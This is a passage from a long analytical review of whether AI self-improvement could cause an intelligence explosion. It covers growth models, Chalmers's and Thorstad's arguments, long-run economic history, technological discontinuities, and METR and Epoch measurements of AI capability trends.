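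Tadepalli's main contribution is to split AI progress into two parts. *Capability* is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and *efficiency* is how much of that work it does per unit of computing power. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit the pace of research, while if only capability improves, the same chips are spread over more tasks and the AI workforce never grows. An explosion needs both to improve fast enough. Tadepalli drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times and found an explosion in 49% of the draws. Efficiency was the weaker part in 80% of them. The 49% depends on the ranges Tadepalli chose for the inputs, and the model leaves out any shortage of chips for experiments, so the figure is not the probability of an explosion.

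### The time between generations

The equations so far treat improvement as continuous, but AI improves in steps, as a company trains a model, uses it for research, and then trains the next. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time and shows that it determines whether growth can reach infinity.

Under the equation dA/dt = A², with A starting at 1 and time measured in years, A reaches infinity after exactly one year. But if the gain of A² arrives all at once at the end of each year, A is 2 after the first year, then 6, 42 and 1,806, and it passes three million at the end of the fifth. This is much faster than exponential growth, but A is finite on every date, because a finite number of finite steps can't add up to infinity. The same is true of any other formula for the gain, however steep, as long as the time between gains never falls below some minimum.

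A can reach infinity in a finite time only if the trips shorten fast enough for infinitely many of them to fit into that time. Solomonoff's speed explosion meets this condition, because each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If trips shorten like that, A reaches infinity even if it gains only 1 on each. But if they take a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of a year and so on, their total time grows without limit, and A is still finite at any given time, however large the gains.

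Continuous growth can also be faster than exponential without reaching infinity. Ord's example is dA/dt = A·log A. If A starts at 2, it reaches about 7 after one year, 168 after two and 1.1 million after three, but it never becomes infinite. This could happen if each AI researcher's productivity rose in proportion to the logarithm of the number of its colleagues. Such growth is a rare borderline case in continuous models, but Ord argues that it becomes the normal result once there is a minimum time between generations of AI. Growth of 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after would therefore not be a sign that AI was approaching infinity.

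Training runs are the most obvious reason to expect a minimum. Chan and colleagues report that a run can now take three months or more. Eth and Davidson reply that more efficient algorithms could make runs shorter and shorter, and companies can also keep improving an existing model without retraining it. But a company that doubles its training efficiency has to choose between finishing the same run in half the time and training a better model in the same time.

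Ord doubts that generation times can get close to zero. An AI can redesign the software tools around it in seconds, but he expects the gains to run out soon unless the model itself improves. Developing a successor to today's chip-printing machines might take decades. He thinks growth could plausibly speed up while machines replace human researchers, settle at a much higher exponential rate, and finally level off.

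Ord's result makes a mathematical singularity unlikely, but a minimum generation time still leaves room for a sudden takeoff. If each generation takes three months and doubles AI's capability, AI becomes 16 times as capable in a year and about a thousand times as capable in two and a half. Ord warns that if AI research ran ten times as fast as it does now, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress, even if the shape of the curve stayed the same.

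### Whether chips would hold up research

AI research needs experiments as well as ideas, and experiments need computing power. Many AI researchers working at once might spend most of their time waiting for chips. Economists measure how well one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is high, researchers can make up for a shortage of chips by designing better and smaller experiments. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing without more experiments.

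In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) worked out under what conditions AI that can replace human researchers would cause an intelligence explosion if the stock of chips stayed fixed.

| How easily labour replaces experiments | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|
| Easily (σ above 1) | λ is greater than β |
| Moderately (σ equal to 1) | λ, multiplied by labour's share of research, is greater than β |
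| With difficulty (σ below 1) | Ideas get easier to find as research advances |

The bottom condition is hard to believe, because it would mean that human researchers could set off an explosion without AI. The middle condition is also demanding. Ho and Whitfill put computing power's share in research at about two-thirds, which leaves a third for labour. Their estimates of λ/β all fall below 1 when divided by three.

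To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages in those years, so they could look at how far the companies shifted from people to chips. They found a σ of 2.58, which means that labour and computing power can easily replace each other. When they assumed that useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the biggest models, and so get more expensive as the models grow, the estimate fell to −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

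The answer depends almost entirely on whether small experiments can show what will work in large models. That can't be settled with these data, which contain only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also lacked figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing power used for training. If that fraction changed over the years, the second estimate could be badly wrong.

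A common reply to the bottleneck argument is that better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. If every doubling of efficiency doubles both the number of AI researchers and the number of experiments they can run, experiments don't become a bottleneck, and an explosion again requires only that λ be greater than β. But this doesn't help if experiments have to scale with the largest models, because the same improvements make those models effectively larger.

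A computing bottleneck might take effect too late to prevent a sudden change. An online post, *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, considers an unlimited supply of vastly superhuman AI researchers when σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power, is slightly below 1 (about 0.83). The chips would limit software progress to about 30 times its present pace, at which a year's progress takes twelve days. This ceiling depends heavily on σ. Under the standard formula, with labour and computing power weighted equally, a σ of 0.83 gives a ceiling of 32 times the present research effort, a σ of 0.5 gives a ceiling of 2, and a σ of zero allows no speed-up.

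In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimated how much AI would have to raise research productivity for progress to keep accelerating with no extra people or chips. They measured AI with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests, and found that each additional point would have to raise productivity by at least 15%. Between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's best public models gained 16 points. Anthropic's staff thought that AI had made them about four times as productive, or 9% more productive per point. Meeting the 15% threshold over those 16 points would have required a more than ninefold gain.

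Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is too high, so the real distance from the threshold was probably larger. They also think the benefit of each point is rising, so AI could cross the threshold later. Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, who both worked on the paper, call its calibration "very loose" in a 2026 note for METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. They reviewed the possible bottlenecks, including data, experiments and the computing power for training, and did not find overwhelming evidence for any of them. They could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

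### Chalmers's argument, premise by premise

Chalmers set out his three steps to superintelligence before anyone had estimated λ and β for AI, and he defends each one separately.

1. **There will be human-level AI before long.** By this Chalmers means within centuries. Besides the argument from brain emulation, he argues that evolution produced human intelligence without any foresight, so engineers, who can plan, should be able to produce it too. This is a good reason to think that human-level AI is possible, but a poor guide to its date, since evolution had hundreds of millions of years and a whole planet to work with.
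2. **Soon afterwards there will be AI more intelligent than any human.** This depends on people reaching human-level AI by a method that they can extend. Having children produces human-level intelligence, but parents can't adjust the method to get steadily cleverer children. Training neural networks looks much more extendible, since more computing power and better algorithms have kept producing better systems. Copying a brain might not be.
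3. **Soon after that there will be superintelligence.** Here Chalmers relies on what he calls the proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportional increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. A machine 10% better than its designers could then build one at least 10% better than itself, and so on.

The models are most useful for assessing the third premise. If intelligence had an agreed scale, gains of 10% a generation would make AI a hundred times as intelligent after 49 generations. That takes about twelve years if a generation lasts three months, and 49 years if it lasts a year. So even if the proportionality thesis is true, whether this happens "soon" depends on how long a generation takes, which the argument doesn't specify.

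Chalmers supports the thesis by observing that small differences in ability between people can lead to large differences in what they design. Alan Turing, for example, helped invent the computer, while the average person invents nothing important. But a comparison between two people at one moment can't show whether the gains would continue once designers had used up the easier ideas.

### Thorstad's objections

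The philosopher David Thorstad challenges this growth assumption in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He disputes the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He thinks the claim needs strong evidence because growth would have to stay fast through many generations of AI, and he gives several reasons to expect that it would not.

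One of Thorstad's arguments is that ideas get harder to find. His best example is computer chips. To keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years, the industry needed about 18 times as many researchers by the 2010s as in the early 1970s. This is good evidence that β is above zero, but it doesn't show that β is greater than λ. Over that period the number of transistors doubled about twenty times, while research effort doubled only about four times. That gives a λ/β of around 5, well above the threshold of 1 for explosive growth. The comparison overstates the contribution of research labour, because chip-making also needed increasingly expensive factories. Thorstad's argument requires ideas to get harder to find faster than the AI workforce grows, and the estimates for AI software don't settle whether they do.

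AI research might also hit this problem sooner than the history of chips suggests. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI research agents to robots that pick low-hanging fruit. If the agents can't make harder discoveries, they will make the easy ones quickly and then stop.

Thorstad's second reason is that the slowest part of a process limits the whole. Suppose that training a model has two stages that each use half the computing power. If AI eliminates almost all the computing needed for one stage but can't improve the other, training becomes at most twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" of this kind, in which AI advances quickly on one part of the work and then stalls. But a bottleneck lasts only until AI learns to do that part too, and in 85% of Tadepalli's draws, AI took over human tasks fast enough for an explosion.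 That calculation assumes that AI's progress on short tasks will continue on long ones.

He also objects that AI faces physical limits, because transistors can't shrink below the size of atoms and chips need energy and money. Nobody disputes that growth must stop somewhere, and Ord's own picture ends with AI levelling off. The disagreement is about whether it stops slightly above human level or far above it, which can't be determined from any of the models. Better software can also get more out of existing chips, so AI wouldn't immediately stop progressing if chips stopped improving.

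Thorstad also argues that intelligence rises much more slowly than the computing power behind it. In chess, exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in players' ratings. Ord replies that chess ratings are logarithmic. Each extra 400 points multiplies the odds of beating a given opponent by ten, so a program whose rating rises linearly is improving exponentially when measured by those odds. Whether progress looks linear or exponential depends on the scale, and neither scale is obviously the right one. Chess ratings also don't measure how much a better AI speeds up the next round of research, which is what matters for an explosion.

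Thorstad is right that the proportionality thesis needs evidence, and Chalmers gave very little. The evidence gathered since then lies on both sides of the threshold. It is too weak to justify either being confident in an explosion or dismissing one.

### What the models can show about dates

The models estimate how long a takeoff lasts but give little information about when it begins. In the calculation by Chan and colleagues, the 17 months start when AI has taken over all AI research, and the equation can't be used to predict whether that happens in 2027 or 2077. Forecasters have to get the starting date from another source, such as trends in what AI can do.

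The time growth takes to reach infinity is also very sensitive to small errors in r. In the worked example at the start, it took 14.4 years with an r of 1.1. With an r of 1.01 it would take 144 years, and with 0.99 it would never happen. Nobody can measure r to within a hundredth, and the estimates of λ/β disagree by far more than that. If the constant k were a tenth as large, every date in the example would also be ten times as far away. Ord raises the more basic problem that whether growth reaches infinity depends on the returns at every later level of AI, including levels nobody has reached, so no measurement made today can settle it. Measuring returns now still gives some evidence, since an explosion is more likely if they are strong than if they are weak.

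Models are better at showing what people should measure. In Tadepalli's model, knowing exactly how fast AI's efficiency is improving would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while knowing all the other inputs would remove only 24%. Published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten. Cunningham and colleagues found no public figures for how much computing power AI companies use to run AIs that do research. The companies could supply these numbers, and Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring them to. Ord would also track the time between one model and the next, since a steady fall in it would be among the clearest early signs of a sudden takeoff.

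## What economic and technological history suggests

Self-improving AI would have a precedent in human history, where growth has also fed on itself. People invent better ways of producing food, the extra food supports more people, and the larger population contains more inventors. Several researchers have used the long record of this loop to study whether growth tends to accelerate, and some have extrapolated their findings into this century.

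### More people, more ideas

*Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) makes two assumptions. The first is that each person's chance of inventing something doesn't depend on how many other people there are, so technology improves at a rate proportional to the population. The second is that, for most of history, population rose until people had barely enough to live on, so it could grow only as fast as technology allowed. Together, these assumptions imply that the population's growth rate should be proportional to its size. In the notation used for AI, r is 2, and growth is hyperbolic.

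Kremer tested this on estimates of world population since one million BC. By these estimates, the population was about 4 million in 10,000 BC, 170 million in the year 1 and 3 billion in 1960. Growth averaged 0.037% a year from 10,000 BC to the year 1, 0.073% from then to 1600, and 2% in the 1960s. Kremer estimated that the growth rate rises with population raised to the power of 1.03, where a power of 1 would mean it rises exactly in proportion. Other versions of the test gave powers between 0.9 and 1.4.

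A separate test comes from the end of the last ice age, when rising seas flooded the land bridges between the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island, and nearly ended contact between them. If larger populations invent more, the larger regions should have developed more advanced technology, and by 1500 they had. The Old World was the most advanced, followed by the Americas, with their cities and calendars, and then by the hunter-gatherers of Australia. Tasmanians lacked even the spear-thrower, and the people of Flinders Island had died out. If land area made no difference, the five regions would fall into this order by chance once in 120 times. The main strength of this evidence is that it doesn't depend on guesses about the population in 5000 BC. But it covers only five regions, which also differed in climate, crops and animals.

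### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, described the same history as a series of growth modes rather than a single accelerating curve. He fitted the modes to estimates of world output by the economic historian Brad De Long, which he extended back to two million BC. Within each mode, output doubles at a fixed interval. Very occasionally, a new and much faster-growing way of producing things appears, stays too small to notice for a long time, and then takes over. Ten years later, Hanson gave a simpler account in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, with a different figure for industry.

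| Growth mode | Doubling time in the 1998 paper | Doubling time in the 2008 article |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years | About 250,000 years |
| Farming | 909 years | About 900 years |
| Industry | 6.3 years | About 15 years |
| Next mode, if the pattern holds | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks | A week to a month |

The last row assumes that the next transition speeds up growth about as much as the earlier ones did, which the article puts at 60-fold and 250-fold. Dividing a 15-year doubling time by these factors actually gives three weeks to three months, though even three months would be extraordinarily fast.

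Hanson's forecast is sudden when measured by duration, although people often cite him for the gradual side because of his debate with Yudkowsky. If the next transition were as gradual as the industrial revolution, he writes, the economy would be doubling every year within three years of the first noticeable change, and might grow a millionfold in the two years after that. When he circulated a revision of the paper, he called his message *Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?*. He and Yudkowsky disagree about whether one project could leave everyone else behind, but the whole world economy could grow at this pace without anyone getting far ahead.

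Hanson concluded that his model was less reliable about timing than about growth rates. Depending on which earlier mode he used for comparison and how he compared them, his estimate for the end of the industrial mode was 1976, 1996, or sometime between 2067 and 2120. When he refitted the model using only data from before 1900, the doubling time for industry barely changed, but the date at which industry would become dominant moved from 2020 to about 2060.

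The evidence for the growth rates is also weak. Hanson has only two transitions between economies to learn from, or three if he counts the earlier growth of animal brains. He based his forecast of a doubling time of two weeks or so on a 6.3-year doubling time that has not appeared. World output took about 19 years to double after 2000.

### Roodman's date of infinity

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, returned to the single curve with proper statistical methods. In his model, the growth rate of world output rises with output raised to a power B. Random shocks also raise or lower the growth rate, and their effects carry forward, so a plague that delays one invention also delays everything that depended on it. Growth is exponential if B is zero and hyperbolic if B is above zero. Using estimates of output since 10,000 BC, Roodman found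 a B of 0.55, which means that each doubling of the economy makes it grow about 46% faster. In the model, the median date for infinite output is 2047, and the chance that output never becomes infinite is about 1 in 10^69.

That tiny probability holds only if the model is right, and neither Roodman nor Ord believes in an infinite economy. The date is also less certain than it looks. Without the shocks, the formula reaches infinity after 1/(B × the growth rate) years. For this to happen 28 years after 2019, the world economy would have had to be growing at about 6.5% a year. It was growing at about half that rate, which would put infinity around 2080. In effect, the model treats the recent slowdown as a run of bad luck that has already ended.

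The date also depends on the data used. When Roodman included estimates from before 10,000 BC, he got 2041 with annual figures after 1950 and 2060 with figures for every tenth year. Using population alone, he got 2175. When he used output per person, the typical simulated history exploded before 6600 BC, so the model doesn't describe how people became richer.

Earlier projections of this kind have already failed. Hanson's best-fitting hyperbola reached infinity in 2004. In 1960, as Roodman recounts, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to 2,000 years of population figures, and it reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. The population is now a little over eight billion, far below that curve. The essay *1960*, on Scott Alexander's earlier blog Slate Star Codex, dates the break with the old trend to about the time of that forecast. Population growth peaked in the 1960s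 and has since halved, to about 1% a year. In the richest economies, output per person has grown by about 2% a year since 1900 with no sign of speeding up, according to Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*.

Kremer's theory allows for the slowdown. He argues that people have fewer children once they become rich enough, so extra output stops producing extra inventors. Roodman's model has no such mechanism, and its predictions are too low for the industrial revolution and too high for every decade since 1960. Roodman takes the projected infinity as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest, and that instability could lead to explosive growth or to collapse. In one of his simulations, growth uses up natural resources just as it begins to explode, and output falls to zero.

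### One curve or several revolutions

All three studies rely on estimates of how many people lived thousands of years ago, when almost no one kept population records. As far as Garfinkel (2020) could tell in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC come from a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Kremer had found similar results using three other sets of estimates, but Roodman notes that scholars have long copied and adjusted one another's figures, so agreement among the estimates is weak support.

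Roodman tested whether errors in the ancient data could mislead him by raising all the early figures, then lowering them all, with larger changes to older figures. The date of infinity stayed between 2043 and 2050. This suggests that errors in a single direction matter little, but it is weak evidence about errors that go in different directions at different times, which could make steady growth look like acceleration.

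Garfinkel accepts that growth sped up enormously around the industrial revolution, but he doubts that it had been speeding up for thousands of years before then. He thinks a one-off transition fits the evidence at least as well. When he fitted an equation like Kremer's to population data ending in 1700, the exponent came out between −0.2 and 0.5. That range includes zero, the value for ordinary exponential growth.

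Christiano answered him in the comments on Garfinkel's post. If population grew fivefold between the years 1 and 1700, the same rate would have produced about 13,000-fold growth in the 10,000 years before that. Kremer's figures show only about fortyfold growth, so growth must have accelerated. But Christiano conceded that this conclusion depends on the estimate of population in the year 1, which may be wrong by a factor of two or more. If population only doubled between the years 1 and 1500, the same method gives hundredfold growth in the preceding 10,000 years, and most of the acceleration disappears.

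Because the data are so poor, much depends on which account seems more plausible beforehand. Christiano prefers one noisy curve because it needs fewer assumptions than several separate modes, and because growth clearly accelerated after 1500, when the records improve. Garfinkel replies that those centuries included a fluke, the arrival of potatoes and maize from the Americas, which fed a much larger population in the Old World. He also thinks that foraging, farming and industrial societies grew for different reasons. Mobile foragers could not build up herds and tools as farmers could, and farming societies were limited to energy from muscle, wood and wind until they turned to coal. Christiano objects that a long list of differences explains a sudden change only if they all changed together. Garfinkel concluded that the two accounts were "at least comparably plausible".

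His criticism weakens the case for a coming explosion less than it might seem, because another revolution could follow the earlier ones. Hanson's forecast of doubling within weeks is based on such a series of separate revolutions. Roodman accepts that growth may come in bursts, but points out that if each burst is shorter and faster than the last, the series can still end in something like a singularity. Neither side has the data to rule out that the industrial revolution was a unique event, which would make the record a much weaker guide to the future.

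### Jumps in single technologies

World output combines so many technologies that a jump in any one of them doesn't show up in the total. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* instead looked for jumps in 38 separate trends, such as the speed of crossing the Atlantic and the length of the longest bridge. It measured each jump by how many years the same gain would have taken at the previous rate of progress. For example, if the fastest ships had been gaining a quarter of a knot every year and then a plane crossed 80 knots faster, the jump would be 320 years. It classed jumps of 10 to 100 years as moderate and longer ones as large.

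The researchers found 88 jumps of at least ten years' progress, of which 39 were large. Twenty of the 38 trends had at least one. Many of these depended on how they drew the earlier trend, and only ten events produced a large jump that was also a clear break from the past. The examples below come from AI Impacts (2015) and *Historic trends in technological progress*.

| Year | Event | What jumped | Years of earlier progress |
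|---|---|---|---|
| 1858 | First transatlantic telegraph cable | Speed of sending a short message | 2,085 |
| 1866 | Second transatlantic telegraph cable | Speed of sending a short message | 1,335 |
| 1919 | First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed of carrying a military payload | 351 |
| 1957 | First intercontinental ballistic missile | Speed of carrying a military payload | About 500 |

The measure exaggerates jumps in fields that had barely been moving, where even a modest advance equals centuries of progress at the earlier rate. The sample also overstates how common jumps are, because AI Impacts looked mainly at technologies where someone had suggested there might be one. *A prior for technological discontinuities* tried to correct for this by checking 50 technologies for big jumps. It found them in 12, and estimated that perhaps four (8%) would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard,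 though it said even that might be too high.

Large jumps are therefore unusual but not extremely rare, and their causes matter more for AI than their number. The Atlantic flight is an example of a threshold effect. Planes were already faster than ships, but they could not set a record until one could carry enough fuel to get across. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* adds neglect as a cause. So few people were working on powered flight that the Wright brothers could make several breakthroughs in quick succession. AI is one of the most heavily funded technologies in history, which makes a jump through neglect unlikely, although a neglected idea within the field could still produce one. A threshold remains possible, but we can't tell from the history of bridges and telegraphs whether general intelligence has one.

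A jump on one measure also need not change much else. Germany's Paris Gun of 1918 fired shells to about six times the height any human-made object had reached before, but it had little effect on the war. A technology can also change the course of a field without a jump in the trend. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition program that helped start the current AI boom, did not count as a jump in AI Impacts' analysis.

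### Why electricity and computers took decades

Even an important invention can be slow to affect the economy. Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, but in 1900 electric motors still drove less than 5% of the machinery in American factories. Their share reached about half around 1920, and factory productivity surged only in the following decade, some forty years after the power station opened.

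The economic historian Paul David, who drew attention to this delay in 1990, attributed it to the way factories worked. A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which turned overhead shafts that drove every machine through belts. Owners who only replaced the engine with a big electric motor saved little. The large gains came from giving each machine its own motor, because managers could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, in lighter buildings on a single floor. That required new factories and new skills, and few owners would scrap a working factory.

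Computers followed a similar course. Businesses began buying them in the 1950s, and in 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that they were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. American output per hour grew by about 1.5% a year from 1973 to 1995, then by nearly 3% a year for about a decade, before growth slowed again. Companies had needed time to redesign their work, train their staff and connect their computers, which were much less useful on their own.

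Both cases are about diffusion, the spread of a technology from its first working version to general use. They are good evidence that the wider economy could take many years to absorb AI, but weak evidence about how fast AI itself can improve, since an AI company can use a new model in its own research without waiting for anyone to rebuild a factory.

### Choosing a reference class

Anyone who forecasts from history has to choose a reference class, the set of past cases that count as similar. AI might belong with electricity and the computer, or with farming and industry, and the forecast depends heavily on the choice.

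A forecaster who regards AI as one more invention can point out that machines have been replacing human labour for more than two centuries. Hanson himself observes that no single technology visibly changed the growth of world output between 1950 and 2003. He explains that most inventions improve one part of a system whose other parts stay the same, so even a major advance does little for the whole. Hundreds of inventions seemed revolutionary at the time, but perhaps two have permanently changed the growth rate of the world economy. On that record, the next invention probably won't change it, and any rise in productivity may take decades.

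The argument for treating AI as a new kind of labour starts from Kremer's loop. Growth stopped accelerating when extra output stopped producing extra people. If AI could do what people do, companies could again turn output into more workers by buying chips, and those workers would produce more output and ideas. The theory that explains the long acceleration and the recent slowdown would then predict that growth accelerates again. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) reports that standard growth models usually predict explosive growth once machines can substitute very effectively for labour.

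Hanson gives practical reasons for the same conclusion, none of which requires machines more intelligent than people. About two-thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages, so cheaper labour would affect almost everything. Factories could make machine workers much faster than parents and schools can produce human ones, and he thinks this alone could double or quadruple growth. The price of computing has also long fallen faster than the economy has grown, and the cost of a machine worker would fall with it.

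The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* objects that a small change in one assumption can overturn such forecasts. In a simple model of an automated economy, output is proportional to capital, including AI workers, raised to a power α. If α is above 1, output reaches infinity, but if it is even slightly below 1, growth eventually fades. This argument is stronger against infinite output than against dramatic change. With an α of 0.95, and ignoring wear and tear, capital would have to grow a thousandfold before its growth rate fell by 30%. Roodman makes nearly the opposite complaint, that conventional growth theory produces steady growth only because economists assume that population or technology grows steadily.

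The two forecasters disagree mainly about whether AI will replace people in nearly all work or only in a large part of it. If important tasks still need people, those tasks will hold back the rest, and AI will look like a very good invention. Neither past growth rates nor a slow start can show which will happen. Hanson, like Moravec, pictures human tasks as land beside a rising ocean of machine ability, but he adds a wide plateau of jobs at nearly the same height. For years the water might only creep up the shore, and economists would rightly compare AI with electricity. Once the water reached the plateau, a small further rise would cover most of its jobs.

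## How AI abilities have grown on tests and work tasks

Tests of AI can help show whether its abilities spread gradually or reach many jobs at once. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), a study from MIT's FutureTech group, names these two patterns. In a "crashing wave", AI goes quickly from nearly always failing at a group of tasks to nearly always succeeding, while it still can't do harder tasks. In a "rising tide", it gets somewhat better at almost everything at once. The best-known measure of AI progress looks like a series of crashing waves, but the MIT group's own measurements look like a rising tide.

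### METR's time horizon

The time horizon of an AI system is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes at a set success rate, usually 50%. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced it for METR and found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method:

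1. METR collects self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with an automatic check for success.
2. Skilled professionals attempt the tasks. The average time of the successful attempts (a geometric mean) becomes the task's length.
3. An AI agent, which is a model equipped with tools, attempts each task six times.
4. Analysts fit an S-shaped curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the logarithm of the task's length.
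5. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the time horizon.

A two-hour horizon therefore refers to how long tasks take people, and agents usually finish them several times faster. An agent with that horizon doesn't have an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people who are new to the project, so a two-hour task is two hours' work for a new freelancer rather than for an experienced employee.

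METR (2026) published new estimates from a larger set of tasks in January and updated them again in November in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best models can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week.

| Models covered | Doubling time of the 50% horizon | Source |
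|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | METR, January 2026 |
| 2023 to 2025 | 131 days | METR, January 2026 |
| 2024 to 2025 | 89 days | METR, January 2026 |
| Recent models, on a set with longer tasks | About 110 days (3.6 months) | Faisal, on METR's November update |

Growth has clearly been faster since about 2024, but there is no sign in the November figure that the doubling time is still shrinking, so the growth looks exponential rather than hyperbolic. The last two rows are only roughly comparable because their sets of tasks differ.

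Exponential growth at this rate is still very fast, multiplying the horizon by ten every year. That would take it from a working week to a working year in about 20 months. At the older rate, a doubling every 196 days, the same change would take three years. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, guessed that the longest horizon would rise from about five hours to 24 by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40. By early March, a new model had already reached about 12 hours, as she reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). By November the horizon was about a working week, or around 40 hours, which was near the top of her range.

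The growth has been fairly smooth as well as fast. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) revisited arguments that much larger training runs might bring an eight-hour horizon by summer 2025. Companies did the larger runs, and progress was about 50% faster than the historical rate, but as of August he had seen no very large jumps.

Some people expect the doublings to speed up again. Their reasoning, as Todd explains in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, is that an AI that can plan and correct its errors well enough for a task of several weeks should also manage one of several months. A reader replied that this isn't true of people, since a junior programmer who can finish a feature in a few weeks can't necessarily lead a project that lasts years. The reply is persuasive about people, but AI systems may not find the same things hard.

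### Measuring beyond the longest tasks

The horizon is the task length at which a model fails half the time, so METR needs tasks that the model fails. Once a model succeeds at most of the longest tasks, its estimated horizon depends on a few failures or lies beyond the range of the data. The January set had 228 tasks, of which only 31 would take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on five of those 31 and estimated the times for the other 26.

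Claude Opus 4.6, the model that upset Cotra's forecast, had a time horizon with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Todd used results from other tests to estimate that Mythos, Anthropic's next major model, would have a horizon of about 40 hours, but the longest task in the set took 30. In May 2026 METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The November set has longer tasks, but most of its human times are also estimates, so a horizon of "a working week" is largely a judgement about how long people would have needed.

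The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons. The forum writer ErnestScribbler recalculated both while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people (*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, 2026). The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every case. But if the people METR timed were systematically faster or slower than typical experts, by about as much as experts differ from one another, every horizon would be wrong by a factor of 2.3. That error would not change the growth rate, because it would affect all models equally. The growth rate could still be wrong if METR used stronger experts for the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not check.

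### Whether progress has sped up

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests for acceleration on four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and an index based on the coding test WeirdML. For each measure, the researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the data up to a cut-off date and checked how well each predicted the next six months. They then moved the cut-off forward and repeated the test. This method is better than fitting a curve to all the data at once, because a flexible curve can match the past closely and still forecast badly.

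The first three measures had sped up. A pair of straight lines predicted them best, one for ordinary models and one for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. When reasoning models arrived in 2024, performance jumped once and then improved two to three times as fast as before. Epoch measured time horizons on a logarithmic scale, so for that measure a steeper line means faster exponential growth. One of the eight curves was a hyperbola, but it was not the best predictor. However, several accelerating curves did nearly as well as the straight lines on any single measure, so the data can't rule out continuing acceleration.

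This looks like a small discontinuity, closer to Hanson's growth modes than to a single accelerating curve. If he is right about the pattern, forecasters can learn little from today's rate about when the next switch will come or how large it will be.

WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions AI companies have not trained their models for. There was also only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so Epoch could have missed a change.

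Some of the apparent speed-up in time horizons may come from measuring tasks by how long they take people. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used results from 26 AIs to work out how much harder tasks become for AI as that time increases. Between 2 and 30 minutes, difficulty hardly rises. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models moved through the 2-to-30-minute range in 2023 and 2024, which must have made progress in those years look faster than it was. But the horizon has kept doubling quickly since then, and Epoch's two other accelerating measures don't use human working time as their scale.

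### The tide in ordinary work

Mertens and colleagues measured a much wider range of work. They selected tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do in each occupation, keeping those that involve text and on which AI seemed likely to save at least 10% of the time. They wrote about 12,000 specific examples of the more than 6,000 tasks that remained. People with experience of the work then judged whether a manager would accept answers from 41 AI models without edits, producing over 60,000 evaluations.

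| Quality of the answer, without edits | Success across all models | Projected for the best models in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| At least minimally sufficient | 60% | 88–97% |
| At least as good as an average worker's | 50% | 85–96% |
| Better than an average worker's | 27% | 78–91% |

On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the best models gave acceptable answers about 60% of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and more than 70% of the time by the third quarter of 2025.

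The researchers see little sign of sudden jumps, mainly because task length made little difference to AI success rates. When a task took ten times as long, an AI with a 60% success rate dropped to about 53%. They estimate that the same change on METR's tasks would cut it to about 34%. In roughly half of the occupational groups, length had no detectable effect. Newer models also improved on older ones by about the same amount on short and long tasks, whereas a sudden jump would have raised success mainly around one length.

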